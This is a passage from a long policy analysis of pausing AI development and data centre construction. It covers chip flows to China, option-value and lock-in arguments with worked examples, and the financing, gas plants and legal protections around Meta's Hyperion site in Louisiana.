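Much therefore depends on foreign chips, and China has been getting them. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. Some seem to have come through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

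Legal sales could matter more. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, which computes about as fast as an H100 but has more memory. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could allow up to a million chips, enough to raise China's total at the end of 2025 by about half. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. For anyone worried about China, the worst combination would be an American freeze that left those sales open, because Nvidia would be looking for new customers just as its largest ones had to stop buying.

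China's models are also closer to the frontier than its share of compute suggests. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks in October 2026, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed as well as the leading closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. A complete 12-month freeze would set an American developer back about 5.5 months, nearly all of that lead. The lead might shrink by less in practice, because followers learn partly by copying the leaders and would have less to copy.

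The argument about China is a weak objection to a short pause with tight export controls, but a much stronger one to a long pause that leaves the chip trade open. It also assumes that China would keep racing whatever the United States did. Supporters of an international treaty want both countries to stop together, but a one-sided freeze provides no way to make China agree.

### What the extra months would be for

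Singapore used its pause to study how the industry could grow with less strain on land, water and power, and then to write rules for choosing among projects. The four operators that won capacity in August 2026 had all promised to exceed the minimum environmental standards, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected* (2026). The boom in Johor didn't defeat the pause's purpose, because Singapore had never tried to reduce the region's total compute.

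It is harder for a pause to improve AI safety, because the safety work would have to be done before developers caught up. Suppose Congress passed the SAFE draft on the first day of a complete 12-month freeze. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months, six months after the freeze ended. By then, developers would have made about as much progress as they would have made in 12 or 13 months without a freeze. The first government tests would therefore be run on models five or six months less advanced than they would otherwise have been. That would help a good deal if the evaluators were hired and trained by then, but very little if Congress spent the time arguing about what to test.

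Safety researchers could also use the months, for instance to build the monitoring equipment that a treaty would need. But they run experiments on AI chips too, and in a freeze they would compete for those chips with companies that can pay more. A legislature that wanted the time used for safety work would probably have to reserve some compute for it.

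## The argument for acting before infrastructure is built

A pause may be worth something even if it produces no safety research, because refusing an unbuilt data centre is usually cheaper than closing one that is running. Campaigners often rely on this argument. Kolhatkar, in *The Fight Against Data Centers Is Bringing Americans Together*, wants a moratorium because technology companies are trying to build in as many places as they can before residents can stop them. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy objects to "irreversible fossil infrastructure" for data centres that may never open. Tech Policy Press' *The Case for a Temporary Moratorium on Large Data Centers in Europe* warns that new sites would tie Europe to American technology companies as well as to fossil fuels.

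Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Building something raises the cost of changing course later.
2. People will learn important facts about its harms only later.
3. Waiting costs less than the choice it preserves is worth.
4. Regulators can already do something useful.

If all four premises are true, regulators should act before construction starts. The premises come from several fields, and some of the people who developed them would not have accepted the conclusion.

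### Where the premises come from

David Collingridge, a British academic, is the usual source for the premises about cost and learning. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that nobody can predict a technology's social consequences early in its life, and that by the time people discover the bad ones, the technology is hard to change. This problem is now known as the Collingridge dilemma, and Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his passage on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, gives a political reason why change becomes hard. People and institutions adjust to a technology, and those who want it to continue then obstruct effective control.

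The dilemma, often cited in favour of early regulation, supports only part of the case for it. If officials can't foresee the harms, they will also have trouble choosing the right rule, which counts against the premise that they can act usefully now.

The historian Thomas Hughes reached a similar view of the difficulty of change by studying electricity grids in *Networks of Power* (1983). According to Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), Hughes thought that a large technical system gains "technological momentum", though he didn't think that machines drive their own development. *Momentum* describes how this happens. Growing companies buy their suppliers and try to control the unions. Power companies extend their grids because it is more efficient to serve a wide area, where demand peaks at different times. Each step adds people and equipment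 that depend on the system.

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, a working paper by the economist W. Brian Arthur, showed how a small early lead can decide which technology wins. Arthur published the best-known version of the idea in 1989. In his example, the first user gains 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, so they pick A. Each new user makes a technology more valuable to the next, so the second user picks A as well. B would have been better for everyone once enough people had joined, but nobody wants to be the first to choose it. *Path Dependence* explains that railway gauges work in a similar way, because a gauge is worth more to a railway when more connecting lines use it.

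The premise about waiting comes from environmental economics. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop a natural area. The French economist Claude Henry published a closely related result the same year. If a government preserves a valley now, it can still build a dam there later, but if it builds the dam now, it can't get the valley back. A government that expects to learn more should therefore count keeping that choice open as a benefit of waiting. Economists call this benefit option value, or "quasi-option value" here. The OECD lists uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn as its three conditions.

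Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, applied the same reasoning to business investment. A company should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of waiting exceeds the value of the information it would gain. Bernanke was writing about ordinary commercial decisions, so the rule does not depend on any special caution about the environment or AI.

### Five kinds of difficulty

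"Irreversible" can mean several things, and a project may be easy to undo in one respect and nearly impossible in another.

| Difficulty | What stands in the way | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Someone has to remove the equipment and restore the site, which may not fully recover | Farmland under a concrete foundation |
| Financial | The owner can't recover the money by selling or reusing what it bought | A substation that suits only one customer |
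| Legal | Permits, contracts or court orders protect the project | A developer's vested right to finish building |
| Political | People who benefit from the project fight to keep it | A town that gets much of its tax revenue from one site |
| Informational | Somebody has copied the data or learned something from them | Location records on another agency's computers |

Infrastructure is very commonly difficult to undo for financial reasons. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) treats most investment spending as largely irreversible, because a company that changes its mind can't get the money back. But past spending is not itself a reason to keep a project going. Suppose a company has spent $3 billion on a data centre and could sell the equipment for $1 billion. The other $2 billion is gone whether the site closes or not. If it closes, society gives up the future use of the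 site. The $2 billion matters mainly because the owner may sue for compensation or lobby against closure.

A project can also last a long time without being hard to undo. A diesel generator may work for 30 years, but a crew can remove it in a day. Conversely, a stolen copy of an AI model may be out of date within two years, but nobody can get it back in the meantime. Liebowitz and Margolis point out in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that a company will sensibly keep an old machine for as long as running it costs less than buying and running a new one. If the old machine costs 6 per item to run and buying and running a new one would cost 9, the company keeps the old one, although an outsider might think it was trapped.

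### The value of waiting, in numbers

Suppose a project brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 30% chance that it will prove harmful, in which case the second period brings a loss of 40 instead. Before the second period begins, the government will know whether the project is harmful.

If nobody can undo the project, building now is worth:

10 + (0.7 × 10) − (0.3 × 40) = 10 + 7 − 12 = 5

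Waiting is the better choice, even though simply comparing expected benefits with expected harms would favour building now. If the government waits, it loses the first 10 in benefits but builds only if the project turns out to be harmless. The probability of that is 0.7, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, more than building now.

Now suppose the government can undo the project at a reversal cost, c, of up to 40. If c were higher, the government would do better to live with the harm. Building now is worth 17 − 0.3c, and waiting is still worth 7.

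| Choice | If harmless (70%) | If harmful (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now, with no way to undo it | 20 | −30 | 5 |
| Build now, and undo it for 35 if harmful | 20 | −25 | 6.5 |
| Wait, then decide | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Build now, and undo it for 10 if harmful | 20 | 0 | 14 |

Waiting is better only if the reversal cost is above about 33, or five sixths of the harm that the reversal would prevent. A project that is merely expensive to undo does not meet that standard, because undoing it would have to be nearly as bad as leaving the harm in place.

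In this example, the government should wait if the chance of harm times the reversal cost is greater than the benefit lost by waiting, which is 10. With a 50% chance of harm, a reversal cost above 20 would justify waiting. With a 5% chance, waiting would not be justified if the worst possible loss were 40, but it would be if the loss were 1,000 and nobody could reverse it, because the expected loss would then be 50 (0.05 × 1,000). A small chance of disaster can therefore justify waiting when the same chance of noise or traffic would not.

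Physical, financial and legal difficulties add to the cost of reversal, while political difficulty mainly makes reversal less likely. If reversal costs only 10 but the government has a one-in-five chance of overcoming the opposition to it, building now is worth 6.8, slightly less than waiting. Informational difficulty can make full reversal impossible on any budget, because removing a camera doesn't erase what unknown people have learned from its recordings.

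### Whether building locks anything in

The American economists Liebowitz and Margolis think other economists often use "lock-in" for situations that are not mistakes, such as when a choice simply lasts or turns out badly in a way nobody could have known. They call lock-in a mistake only when people knew, or could have found out, that another choice was better, had a workable way to make it, and still ended up with the worse one. They think this happens only under very restrictive conditions, because anyone who sees the mistake coming can usually profit by preventing it.

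Their main example is the video recorder. Sony began selling its Betamax machine in April 1975, with tapes that lasted one hour. Its rivals' format, VHS, used a larger cassette. In the summer of 1977, the American company RCA began selling VHS machines that could record for four hours, long enough for a football game. Sony had had the American market almost to itself for two years, but VHS was outselling Betamax there within months. Buyers preferred VHS despite Betamax's head start and growing number of users.

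They also explain how the better option can win in a case like Arthur's. Suppose that 100 companies will eventually move to one of two places. A single landowner at the better place could profitably spend up to 2,090 to attract the early arrivals, while a landowner at the other could spend no more than 1,450. The landowner at the better place can therefore outbid the other, even though the first company would gain less there than at the worse place without the payment.

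This is a good reply to the claim that an early lead always decides the outcome, but it is a weaker objection to acting early. The example with the loss of 40 requires only a real chance of regret and a high cost of undoing the project, not a foolish choice or a failure to coordinate. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that people often regret long-lasting decisions made with limited knowledge. They don't count these decisions as inefficient, because nobody knew better at the time, but a government that expects useful information next year can take that into account today.

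The landowner's solution also works only if someone owns what is at stake. In Southaven, no single owner of the neighbourhood's air could have paid xAI to use cleaner turbines and then collected the benefit. *Path Dependence* (Margolis and Liebowitz, 1998) reports no empirical support for inferior lock-in in private markets, but notes that "in nonmarket contexts less is known". Zoning boards, monopoly utilities and police departments make most of the decisions that matter here, so evidence about video recorders is of limited use. Nuclear power may be a better comparison. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites research which found that military needs shaped the choice of reactor technology more than safety or efficiency did, and that the industry then stayed with that technology.

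Large systems can also lose momentum. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, by Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, extends Hughes's account to mature systems and finds that they can change shape, face serious opposition or shrink. NRDC's *The Global AI Buildout Needs Energy Transition Guardrails* warns that new gas plants could become "tomorrow's fossil lock-in" but also says the path of data centre construction is not predetermined.

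The premise is therefore true in a weak form, since building something nearly always makes changing course more expensive. The argument holds only if the increase is very large, and its size varies from one data centre or camera network to the next.

### Whether waiting brings knowledge

Arrow and Fisher assumed that people would gain new information whether or not anyone developed the land. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning". The assumption is reasonable for some questions about data centres. A town can measure a river before a company builds beside it, and people can find out from existing data centres whether cooling fans disturb sleep. The assumption is much weaker for questions about what a more capable AI model will do, because people may have to build and use the model to find out.

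The worked example also assumed that waiting would reveal the truth for certain. Suppose instead that the government spends the first period on a study that has only a 50% chance of detecting a real harm. If the study finds no harm, the government builds and sometimes still loses 40. Waiting is then worth only 1. More generally, if the chance of detecting a real harm is q, waiting is worth 12q − 5, or zero if that is negative, since the government can decide never to build. Waiting is better than building irreversibly only if q is above 83%. New York's study of water, noise and electricity demand might come close to that for some local harms, but a one-year study of whether AI will eliminate most office jobs almost certainly would not.

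Gans compares regulators who learn by watching the real use of AI with regulators who learn from laboratory research that makes progress as time passes. In his paper, an optimist is a regulator who would adopt AI on the evidence already available, and a pessimist is one who would not. The table shows how the chance to learn changes the best level of adoption at the start:

| How the regulator learns | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
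|---|---|---|
| By watching real use | Adopt faster | Optimists should slow down, and some pessimists should speed up |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists should slow down, and pessimists should not change |

The case for delay depends on both irreversibility and a regulator who would otherwise go ahead. If a regulator can reverse its decision and learns only from experience, delay postpones the discovery of harm. Laboratory tests also miss some effects. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that seems harmless in the short term but changes people's behaviour more broadly once a company deploys it.

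The value of a trial project depends on how much it can reveal at a small scale. In the example, if nobody can undo what they build and only building reveals the harm, a project one tenth of the full size that settles the question completely is worth 6.8, nearly as much as waiting for perfect information. Gans assumes instead that the chance of discovering the harm equals the share of the technology in use. The small trial then has only a one-in-ten chance of detecting the harm and is worth 0.5, and the best plan is to build about 92% at once. A small data centre could reveal a lot about fan noise, but very little about what happens when a developer trains a model with ten times more compute than anyone has used before.

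Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a more cautious result because they assume that society learns about the risks over time. In their model, the best policy is gradual adoption, usually slow at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. People who expect AI to advance quickly could therefore have more reason to slow its adoption than people who expect little from it.

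Regulators probably learn both from what gets built and from the passage of time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns in both ways, and that cares too little about harm to others or gains too much from success. The regulator doesn't know what the company has learned. The paper proves that a cap on growth in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives, gives the best guaranteed result for society. The company can grow more slowly than the cap without a penalty, and it may choose to because it also gains from keeping the option to stop. The regulator has no reason to abandon such a cap halfway through, which is not true of other rules that offer the same guarantee.

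A government could apply this idea to construction by approving a number of megawatts each year and revising it after each round. Singapore does something similar now, though to conserve land, water and electricity. The proof doesn't help anyone choose the number, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should decide it and how to enforce it.

They also look back at the 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause the largest training runs for six months. In June 2026 they judged that the proposal now seemed premature, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal. That outcome is useful evidence about how people learn, but it can't show that a pause would have been the wrong choice in 2023. In the worked example, waiting is the better decision even though the irreversible project turns out to be harmless 70% of the time. Judging the letter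 fairly would require estimating the chance of serious harm using only what people knew in 2023.

Even if a pause would bring useful knowledge, starting it immediately may not be best. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares early and late pauses of the same length. A later pause can produce more safety knowledge because stronger models make the research more productive. Knowledge from an early pause may also lose value as AI changes. If half of it becomes useless with each unit of progress in capability, only an eighth remains useful after three units. But waiting leaves people unprotected against the dangers that come first. The early pause is better if safety research is equally productive at every stage and all of its results stay useful, though these assumptions fit research on today's AI models poorly.

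### What waiting gives up

*Irreversible and Catastrophic*, by the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, advises regulators who know little about the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm to pay for an "option" to prevent it later. It also warns that both acting and not acting may cause irreversible harm. If a pause in AI development delays the discovery of a medicine by a year, patients whom the medicine would have saved will die during that year.

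Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, adds that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time doesn't run backwards. He suggests two narrower meanings: the loss of flexibility, and the loss of something distinctive or even unique. If a town refuses a data centre, a year's tax revenue from it is gone for good, but money from another source can replace most of it. Nothing could replace an ancient burial ground destroyed by building on the same site. The distinction helps separate serious claims of irreversibility from complaints about ordinary losses, and it applies equally to losses from building and from waiting.

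In the worked example, waiting gives up a first-period benefit of 10. If that benefit were 13, building now would be worth 8 and would be better than waiting, even if the project could not be undone. The case for waiting also depends on who bears the loss. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that irreversibility is a reason for caution in more situations than economists had generally recognised, but not when people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later. A town that needs revenue this year to keep a school open could be in that position.

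A pause may also never end. The Washington Examiner's *We've seen the data center hysterics before* compares the campaign against data centres with the American retreat from nuclear power. It notes that nuclear plants have supplied about 19% of the country's electricity since the late 1980s, while China now has 61 reactors and is building 39 more. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because American nuclear output has grown along with total generation over that period, and because cost overruns and slower growth in demand did more than any legal pause to end new orders.

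A closer precedent is California's 1976 ban on new nuclear plants, which was to last until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their most radioactive waste permanently. It had not done so by 2025. S. 4214 has the same weakness, because its pause might never end. The pauses in Singapore and at AEP Ohio ended because in each case one authority could write the new rules and then lift the pause.

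If there is more than about a 29% chance that the pause would continue after the project had proved harmless, waiting is worth less than 5 in the example, so building now is better. Pauses can gain political supporters just as data centres can. Companies that already own data centres would earn more while new ones were illegal, so some might quietly prefer the pause to last. Some voters want a permanent ban from the start. Kolhatkar notes that Monterey Park, California, became the first American city where voters passed one. Those voters may be right about their own city, but the value of keeping a choice open can't justify a permanent ban.

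### Whether regulators can act usefully this early

Early rules can easily set the wrong test. The 2023 reporting threshold would have missed GPT-5, and the rack test in S. 4214 covers a bank. Companies also plan around early rules, so a bad one can be difficult to replace. Collingridge's dilemma therefore applies to regulations as well as to the technologies they cover.

A moratorium requires less knowledge than a technical standard, but it also does less. Depp points out that it builds no generators or transformers and does not speed up the approval of power lines. If the data centres move elsewhere, the state loses the investment and the national supply shortage remains. Jacobin makes a similar criticism from the left, calling blocking construction a tempting shortcut when the real challenge is to build democratic oversight of AI.

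The possibility of relocation weakens the case for refusing a project more when the harm crosses borders than when it is local. Suppose a state refuses the project in the example and the company builds it across the border. If the harm is local, such as damage to a river, the state avoids it and waiting is still worth 7. If the harm comes from an AI model that anyone can use over the internet, the state suffers it anyway. Even on the generous assumption that the state also gets the second-period benefits from the site across the border, waiting is then worth 7 − 12 = −5, compared with 5 for building at home. The argument for early action is therefore much stronger for a single state trying to protect its water than for one trying to slow AI. An agreement that covered most of the places where companies could build would improve the case for slowing AI.

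Regulators can approve a project with conditions instead of stopping it or approving it unconditionally. Collingridge's remedy was to prefer technologies and decisions that people can correct cheaply if they turn out to be wrong. In the example, a permit condition that reduced the reversal cost from 40 to 10 would raise the value of building now from 5 to 14, twice the value of waiting. The condition would be worth having even if it cost 6. Officials could lower the reversal cost without predicting which harm would appear, either by requiring a developer to pay in advance for dismantling the site, as Related Digital agreed to do at Saline, or by writing a right to cancel into a contract.

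Gans argues that if a government reduces the harm itself, by investing in better cybersecurity or support for people who lose their jobs, it has less to lose from a wrong decision about AI and less need to find out everything first. He also suggests funding alternative types of AI, because a regulator who discovers a serious fault in the dominant type can do little if nobody has developed another.

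The timing of such conditions matters most for data. Several years after a building opens, its owner can still set money aside for demolition, at some extra expense, but a limit on how long a police department keeps its camera records has to be in place before other agencies copy them.

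## How hard data centres are to undo

Closing a data centre means dealing with assets that last for very different lengths of time. In its annual report for 2024, Amazon spreads the cost of a building over up to 40 years, but it cut the expected life of some servers from six years to five because AI hardware was improving so fast. According to the *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms* (Alliance for Affordable Energy and Union of Concerned Scientists, 2026), a Louisiana utility will write off the three gas plants it is building for Meta over 30 years. MISO, the grid operator for most of Louisiana and much of the Midwest, has counted the benefits of new high-voltage lines over up to 40 years.

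| Asset | Expected life | Generations of servers in that time |
|---|---|---|
| AI servers | 5 years | 1 |
| Gas plant | 30 years | 6 |
| High-voltage line | 40 years | 8 |
| Building | Up to 40 years | Up to 8 |

These figures are for accounting and planning. Many gas plants and power lines run longer, and an owner may keep old chips for less demanding work.

Computing is the easiest part of a data centre to stop. In July 2024 a power line fault in Northern Virginia caused data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts to drop off the grid within minutes, according to NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids. The data centres switched to backup power rather than shutting down, but the grid coped with the sudden loss of load. A planned closure would be safer because it could happen in stages. The owner could then sell the chips or move them elsewhere, which would make closure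 cheaper but would not reduce the total amount of compute in the world.

### Hyperion and its gas plants

Meta's Hyperion project in Richland Parish, Louisiana, is the clearest case of infrastructure that outlasts the chips it is built for. Meta first put the cost at $10 billion, but by July 2026 the figure had passed $50 billion. The site could draw 5 gigawatts when it is complete in about 2032.

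In August 2025 the Louisiana Public Service Commission allowed the local utility, Entergy, to build three gas plants for the project. Environmental, consumer and industrial groups had objected, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025). Meta has since agreed to pay for seven more. The ten plants could supply more than 5 million homes, according to Blum's *Meta orders 10 gas-fired power plants for its Hyperion AI campus* (2026). The table combines details from Mckendry's *Two hearings stand between Meta and its power buildout* (2026) with figures that Entergy announced in March.

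| | First three plants | Seven more plants |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 2,262 MW | Over 5,200 MW |
| New high-voltage lines | About 60 miles | About 240 miles |
| Status in early December 2026 | Approved, with work on two under way since December 2025 | Awaiting a vote on 16 December |

Hawkins (2026) reports in *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval* that one of the plants under construction is already over its original budget. Opponents of the seven additional plants have asked a judge to stop the December vote. They say the commission adopted its fast-track procedure without telling the public (Hawkins, 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*).

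### Who pays if Meta leaves

The power contract for the first three plants lasts 15 years, with up to three extensions of five years each. It will therefore cover the plants' full 30-year life only if the customer renews every time. While the contract lasts, minimum monthly charges are supposed to cover each year's cost of the plants. Entergy originally expected to spend $3.2 billion on them. If it writes this off evenly, half will remain when the first 15 years end:

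$3.2 billion × 15/30 = $1.6 billion

Entergy has 1.1 million customers in Louisiana, so that averages about $1,450 each, although a factory would pay far more than a household.

Other customers could well have to pay some of it. Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025), whose terms the commission approved, treats the plants as resources for all of Entergy's customers and entitles the company to a reasonable opportunity to recover what it prudently spent on building them. If the money it has set aside from the data centre's payments runs out, Entergy can ask the commission to let it recover the whole shortfall. A customer that ends the contract early owes a termination fee, and the commission must approve how Entergy uses it.

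But the plants would still work, and Entergy could use them to serve other customers. Larry Hand, an Entergy vice president, said that if Meta left after 15 years, the utility would have "a gift paid for by Meta" to replace ageing plants in 2041, according to BIZ Magazine. This is plausible for the first three plants, because Entergy already expected before the Meta deal to need two plants of the same type and two smaller turbines between 2041 and 2044.

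Hand's argument is much weaker for ten plants, because Entergy had no plans to replace anything close to 7,400 megawatts in those years. Singerman (2026) puts Entergy's planned spending on gas plants for Meta at $12.9 billion in *Data centers' AI boom spurs new natural gas power plans*. If the contracts covered only half of the plants' life, almost $6.5 billion would remain uncovered.

The commission could refuse to let Entergy pass the loss on to customers. Its consultant, Lane Sisung, told commissioners that customers might have to cover leftover costs but that he did not think it likely. Logan Burke of the Alliance for Affordable Energy, a consumer group, was less confident that the commission would make Entergy absorb a loss. "Historically the commission has not done that," Burke said in News From The States' *Entergy Louisiana gains regulatory approval*. After a South Carolina utility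 abandoned two half-built nuclear reactors in 2017, the state's regulator barred it from recovering $1.96 billion, but only after finding that the company had deliberately withheld information. Customers still had to pay for much of the rest.

In October 2025 Meta announced that funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl would own 80% of the project. Meta kept 20% and became the tenant, under a first lease that runs for four years from 2029. The Alliance for Affordable Energy and the Union of Concerned Scientists argue that Meta can now leave in 2033 and that customers have lost most of their protection. They overstate the change, because ending the lease would not end the power contract. A company called Laidley, not Meta, signed that contract and is still bound by it.

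The two groups' better argument is that Laidley might be unable to pay. Laidley now belongs to the joint venture, whose only asset is the data centre. Meta guaranteed some of Laidley's debts when it owned the company, but the guarantee is capped, and the groups doubt that Entergy could still enforce it. Bondholders seem better protected, since Meta has promised to cover their losses if it leaves and the site sells for too little. The commission refused to investigate the arrangement, according to Earthjustice's *Consumer Groups Alarmed as Louisiana PSC Declines to Take Up Probe*.

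IEEFA's *Entergy's data center-driven natural gas buildout will cost Louisiana residents* (2026) repeats the warning about leftover costs and says the ten plants will lock in gas for decades. IEEFA is an energy research group that favours moving away from fossil fuels. Cathy Kunkel, who wrote the report, also testified for the two groups that wanted the investigation, so it is not independent support. Entergy replies that Meta will pay its full cost of service and that the two deals will bring other customers about $2.65 billion in benefits. Both sides could be right if Meta pays in full while it stays and other customers pay after it leaves.

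### When the law protects a developer

If a town changes its rules during construction, the developer may already have a vested right to finish. States differ mainly in how early this protection begins.

| State | When protection usually begins | Is a complete building permit application enough? |
|---|---|---|
| California | The developer has a building permit and has done substantial work in good faith | No |
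| Michigan | The developer has a permit and has done substantial construction | No |
| Virginia | Officials have approved the specific project and the developer has spent heavily in reliance on that | No, but an earlier rezoning may be |
| Texas | The developer files its first permit application | Yes, with some exceptions |
| Washington | The developer files a complete building permit application | Yes |

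California's rule can be harsh on developers. In *Avco Community Developers v. South Coast Regional Commission* (1976), a developer had spent more than $2 million preparing its land, with the county's approval, but had no building permit when a new coastal law took effect. The state's supreme court held that the company had no vested right to build. In Texas, it would probably have gained protection from new city rules years earlier. A moratorium in Texas therefore has to take effect before developers apply for permits, whereas one in California can still stop projects at a fairly late stage.

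An approval can also turn out to be invalid. In December 2023 Prince William County, Virginia, rezoned about 2,100 acres for one of the world's largest groups of data centres. In August 2025 a judge voided the rezoning because the county had not given the public proper notice.

A vested right usually lets the owner finish the building and keep using it, but doesn't exempt the site from later rules on pollution, electricity or AI models. It also protects the owner mainly against local governments. Congress could override the right, and S. 4214 would do so by stopping work in progress. The developer would then have to argue that the Constitution entitles it to compensation.

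That argument often fails. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), Los Angeles had banned brickmaking in an area where houses had grown up around an existing brickyard. The owner said his land was worth $800,000 for making bricks and $60,000 for anything else. The US Supreme Court upheld the ban without requiring compensation. Under the case-by-case test that courts use today, a large loss still does not by itself entitle an owner to compensation.

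State law can give owners more protection. Under a 2023 Texas law, a city that uses a zoning change to end an existing lawful use must either pay the owner for the lost value and the costs of closing, or let the owner keep operating long enough to recover that amount.

Suppose a city bans a data centre that consists of a $1 billion building and $2 billion of chips. The owner sells the chips for $1.2 billion and the building, as a warehouse, for $300 million. The loss is $1.5 billion, and a Texas city might owe the owner all of it. If the ban gave five years' notice, the loss would be closer to $700 million, nearly all of it on the building, because the chips would be near the end of their expected life when the ban took effect.

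Tax agreements are a smaller barrier. Louisiana gives data centres rebates on the equipment they buy or lease. If a state makes such a promise by contract, the US Constitution limits the state's power to break it, and the Supreme Court first treated a tax exemption as a contract in 1812. But a tax break normally promises a company a lower bill, not a right to run its site indefinitely. If the company stops buying equipment, the state stops losing revenue. A long power contract is harder to undo, because somebody has to pay for the power plant whether or not the chips are running.

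### Who would defend a site

*Understanding Carbon Lock-in* (2000), by the American scholar Gregory Unruh, explains why an energy system can survive after better alternatives appear. A utility builds power plants, and its regulator lets it earn a return on them. Cheap, reliable supply encourages people to use more electricity, so the utility asks to build more, and the regulator agrees because its job is to keep supply adequate. Suppliers, workers and towns come to depend on the system and defend it. Unruh calls the combination a "techno-institutional complex" and expects it to delay change for a long time, though not for ever.

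Louisiana bought the land for the Hyperion data centre in 2006, hoping to attract a car factory that never came. Foster Campbell, the area's commissioner, said north Louisiana had waited "a long, long time for" the data centre. He also said that one nearby parish had lost 21% of its people in ten years, according to the transcript published by the Louisiana Public Service Commission (2025). The Commission's *Minutes from August 20, 2025 Open Session* (2025) record that commissioners voted four to one for the power plants, on a motion from Campbell that stressed jobs and poverty.

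Once the plants are running, Entergy and the commission will both want a large customer to help pay for them, so they will have a reason to keep Hyperion open, or to look for another data centre if Meta leaves. Unruh's theory fits the gas plants better than the AI, because the plants need a buyer for their electricity, whatever the buyer uses it for.

More efficient chips probably wouldn't free the power plants either, because a company that can do twice as much work with the same power may do so instead of using less power. *Plateau That Never Comes* (Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) examined the sustainability reports of Google, Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Meta and the data centre company Equinix. All five presented continued growth as compatible with sustainability, and none offered a credible cap on total demand. The paper did not examine whether a government could close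 a site, so it supports only part of the argument about lock-in.

There is very little direct evidence that politics has blocked a reversal. No government seems to have tried to close a large working AI data centre permanently, so nobody knows how hard its workers, investors and users would fight the closure. Maine's governor vetoed a pause in order to protect the project in Jay, but that site was not yet running. Louisiana's commission refused to investigate Meta's financing, but the groups had asked for a review and better guarantees, not closure.

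Georgia offers somewhat better evidence that early decisions limit what later officials can do. In November 2025, voters there replaced two members of the state utility commission after a campaign about electricity bills. In December, before the winners took office, the commission approved nearly 10,000 megawatts of new power capacity, mostly for data centres. The election also shows that voters can punish officials for supporting data centres, so local politics will not always protect a site.

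### Cancelled, converted and sold sites

Companies fairly often abandon data centre projects before building them. In April 2025 Microsoft shelved plans to spend $1 billion on data centres at three sites in Licking County, Ohio, and said that farming could continue on two of the sites. Developers can also press on after a local government rejects a project. Tucson's city council rejected a large data centre called Project Blue in August 2025, but the developer continued with plans for the same land under county rules.

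Owners can convert finished sites to other uses. IREN, an Australian company that began as a Bitcoin miner, is gradually converting its mines to AI. In November 2025 it signed a $9.7 billion contract to provide Microsoft with computing power, and it is renting capacity at its site in Childress, Texas, to Nvidia. The conversion takes work. In 2024 an investor sued IREN, alleging that Childress lacked the cooling and backup power for AI computing and that the company had misled shareholders about this.

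These conversions are evidence against the claim that an owner can't recover its money, since a building with a large grid connection is valuable to more than one industry. They are much less encouraging for anyone who wants the electricity use to stop, because the sites kept drawing power after the miners left or changed business.

Investors can retreat too. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American share index, fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026) reported that an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) listed worries about financing and returns, and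 about whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow construction.

A fall in share prices makes new projects harder to finance, but it may not close existing ones. A data centre might cost $10 billion to build, earn $1.5 billion a year and cost $500 million a year to run. If its owner couldn't repay its loans and went bankrupt, a buyer who paid $4 billion for the site would make $1 billion a year by keeping the chips running. The buyer would have a reason to switch them off only if annual revenue fell below the $500 million running cost. A crash could therefore stop half the planned gas plants in a state while leaving nearly every finished data centre open.

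### Which parts are hard to reverse

The five kinds of difficulty apply quite differently to the computing and to the power supply:

| Difficulty | The data centre | Gas plants and power lines built for it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Weak, because the chips can stop within minutes and the owner can move them | Moderate, because crews can dismantle them but would be scrapping equipment with decades of use left |
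| Financial | Moderate, and weaker as the chips age | Strong, because somebody must pay off the cost over about 30 years |
| Legal | Weak before permits, often strong once construction is well under way | Strong, because the utility has a right to seek recovery of its costs |
| Political | Plausible but almost untested | Plausible, with some support from Georgia |
| Informational | Weak for the site, very strong for any model that people have copied | None |

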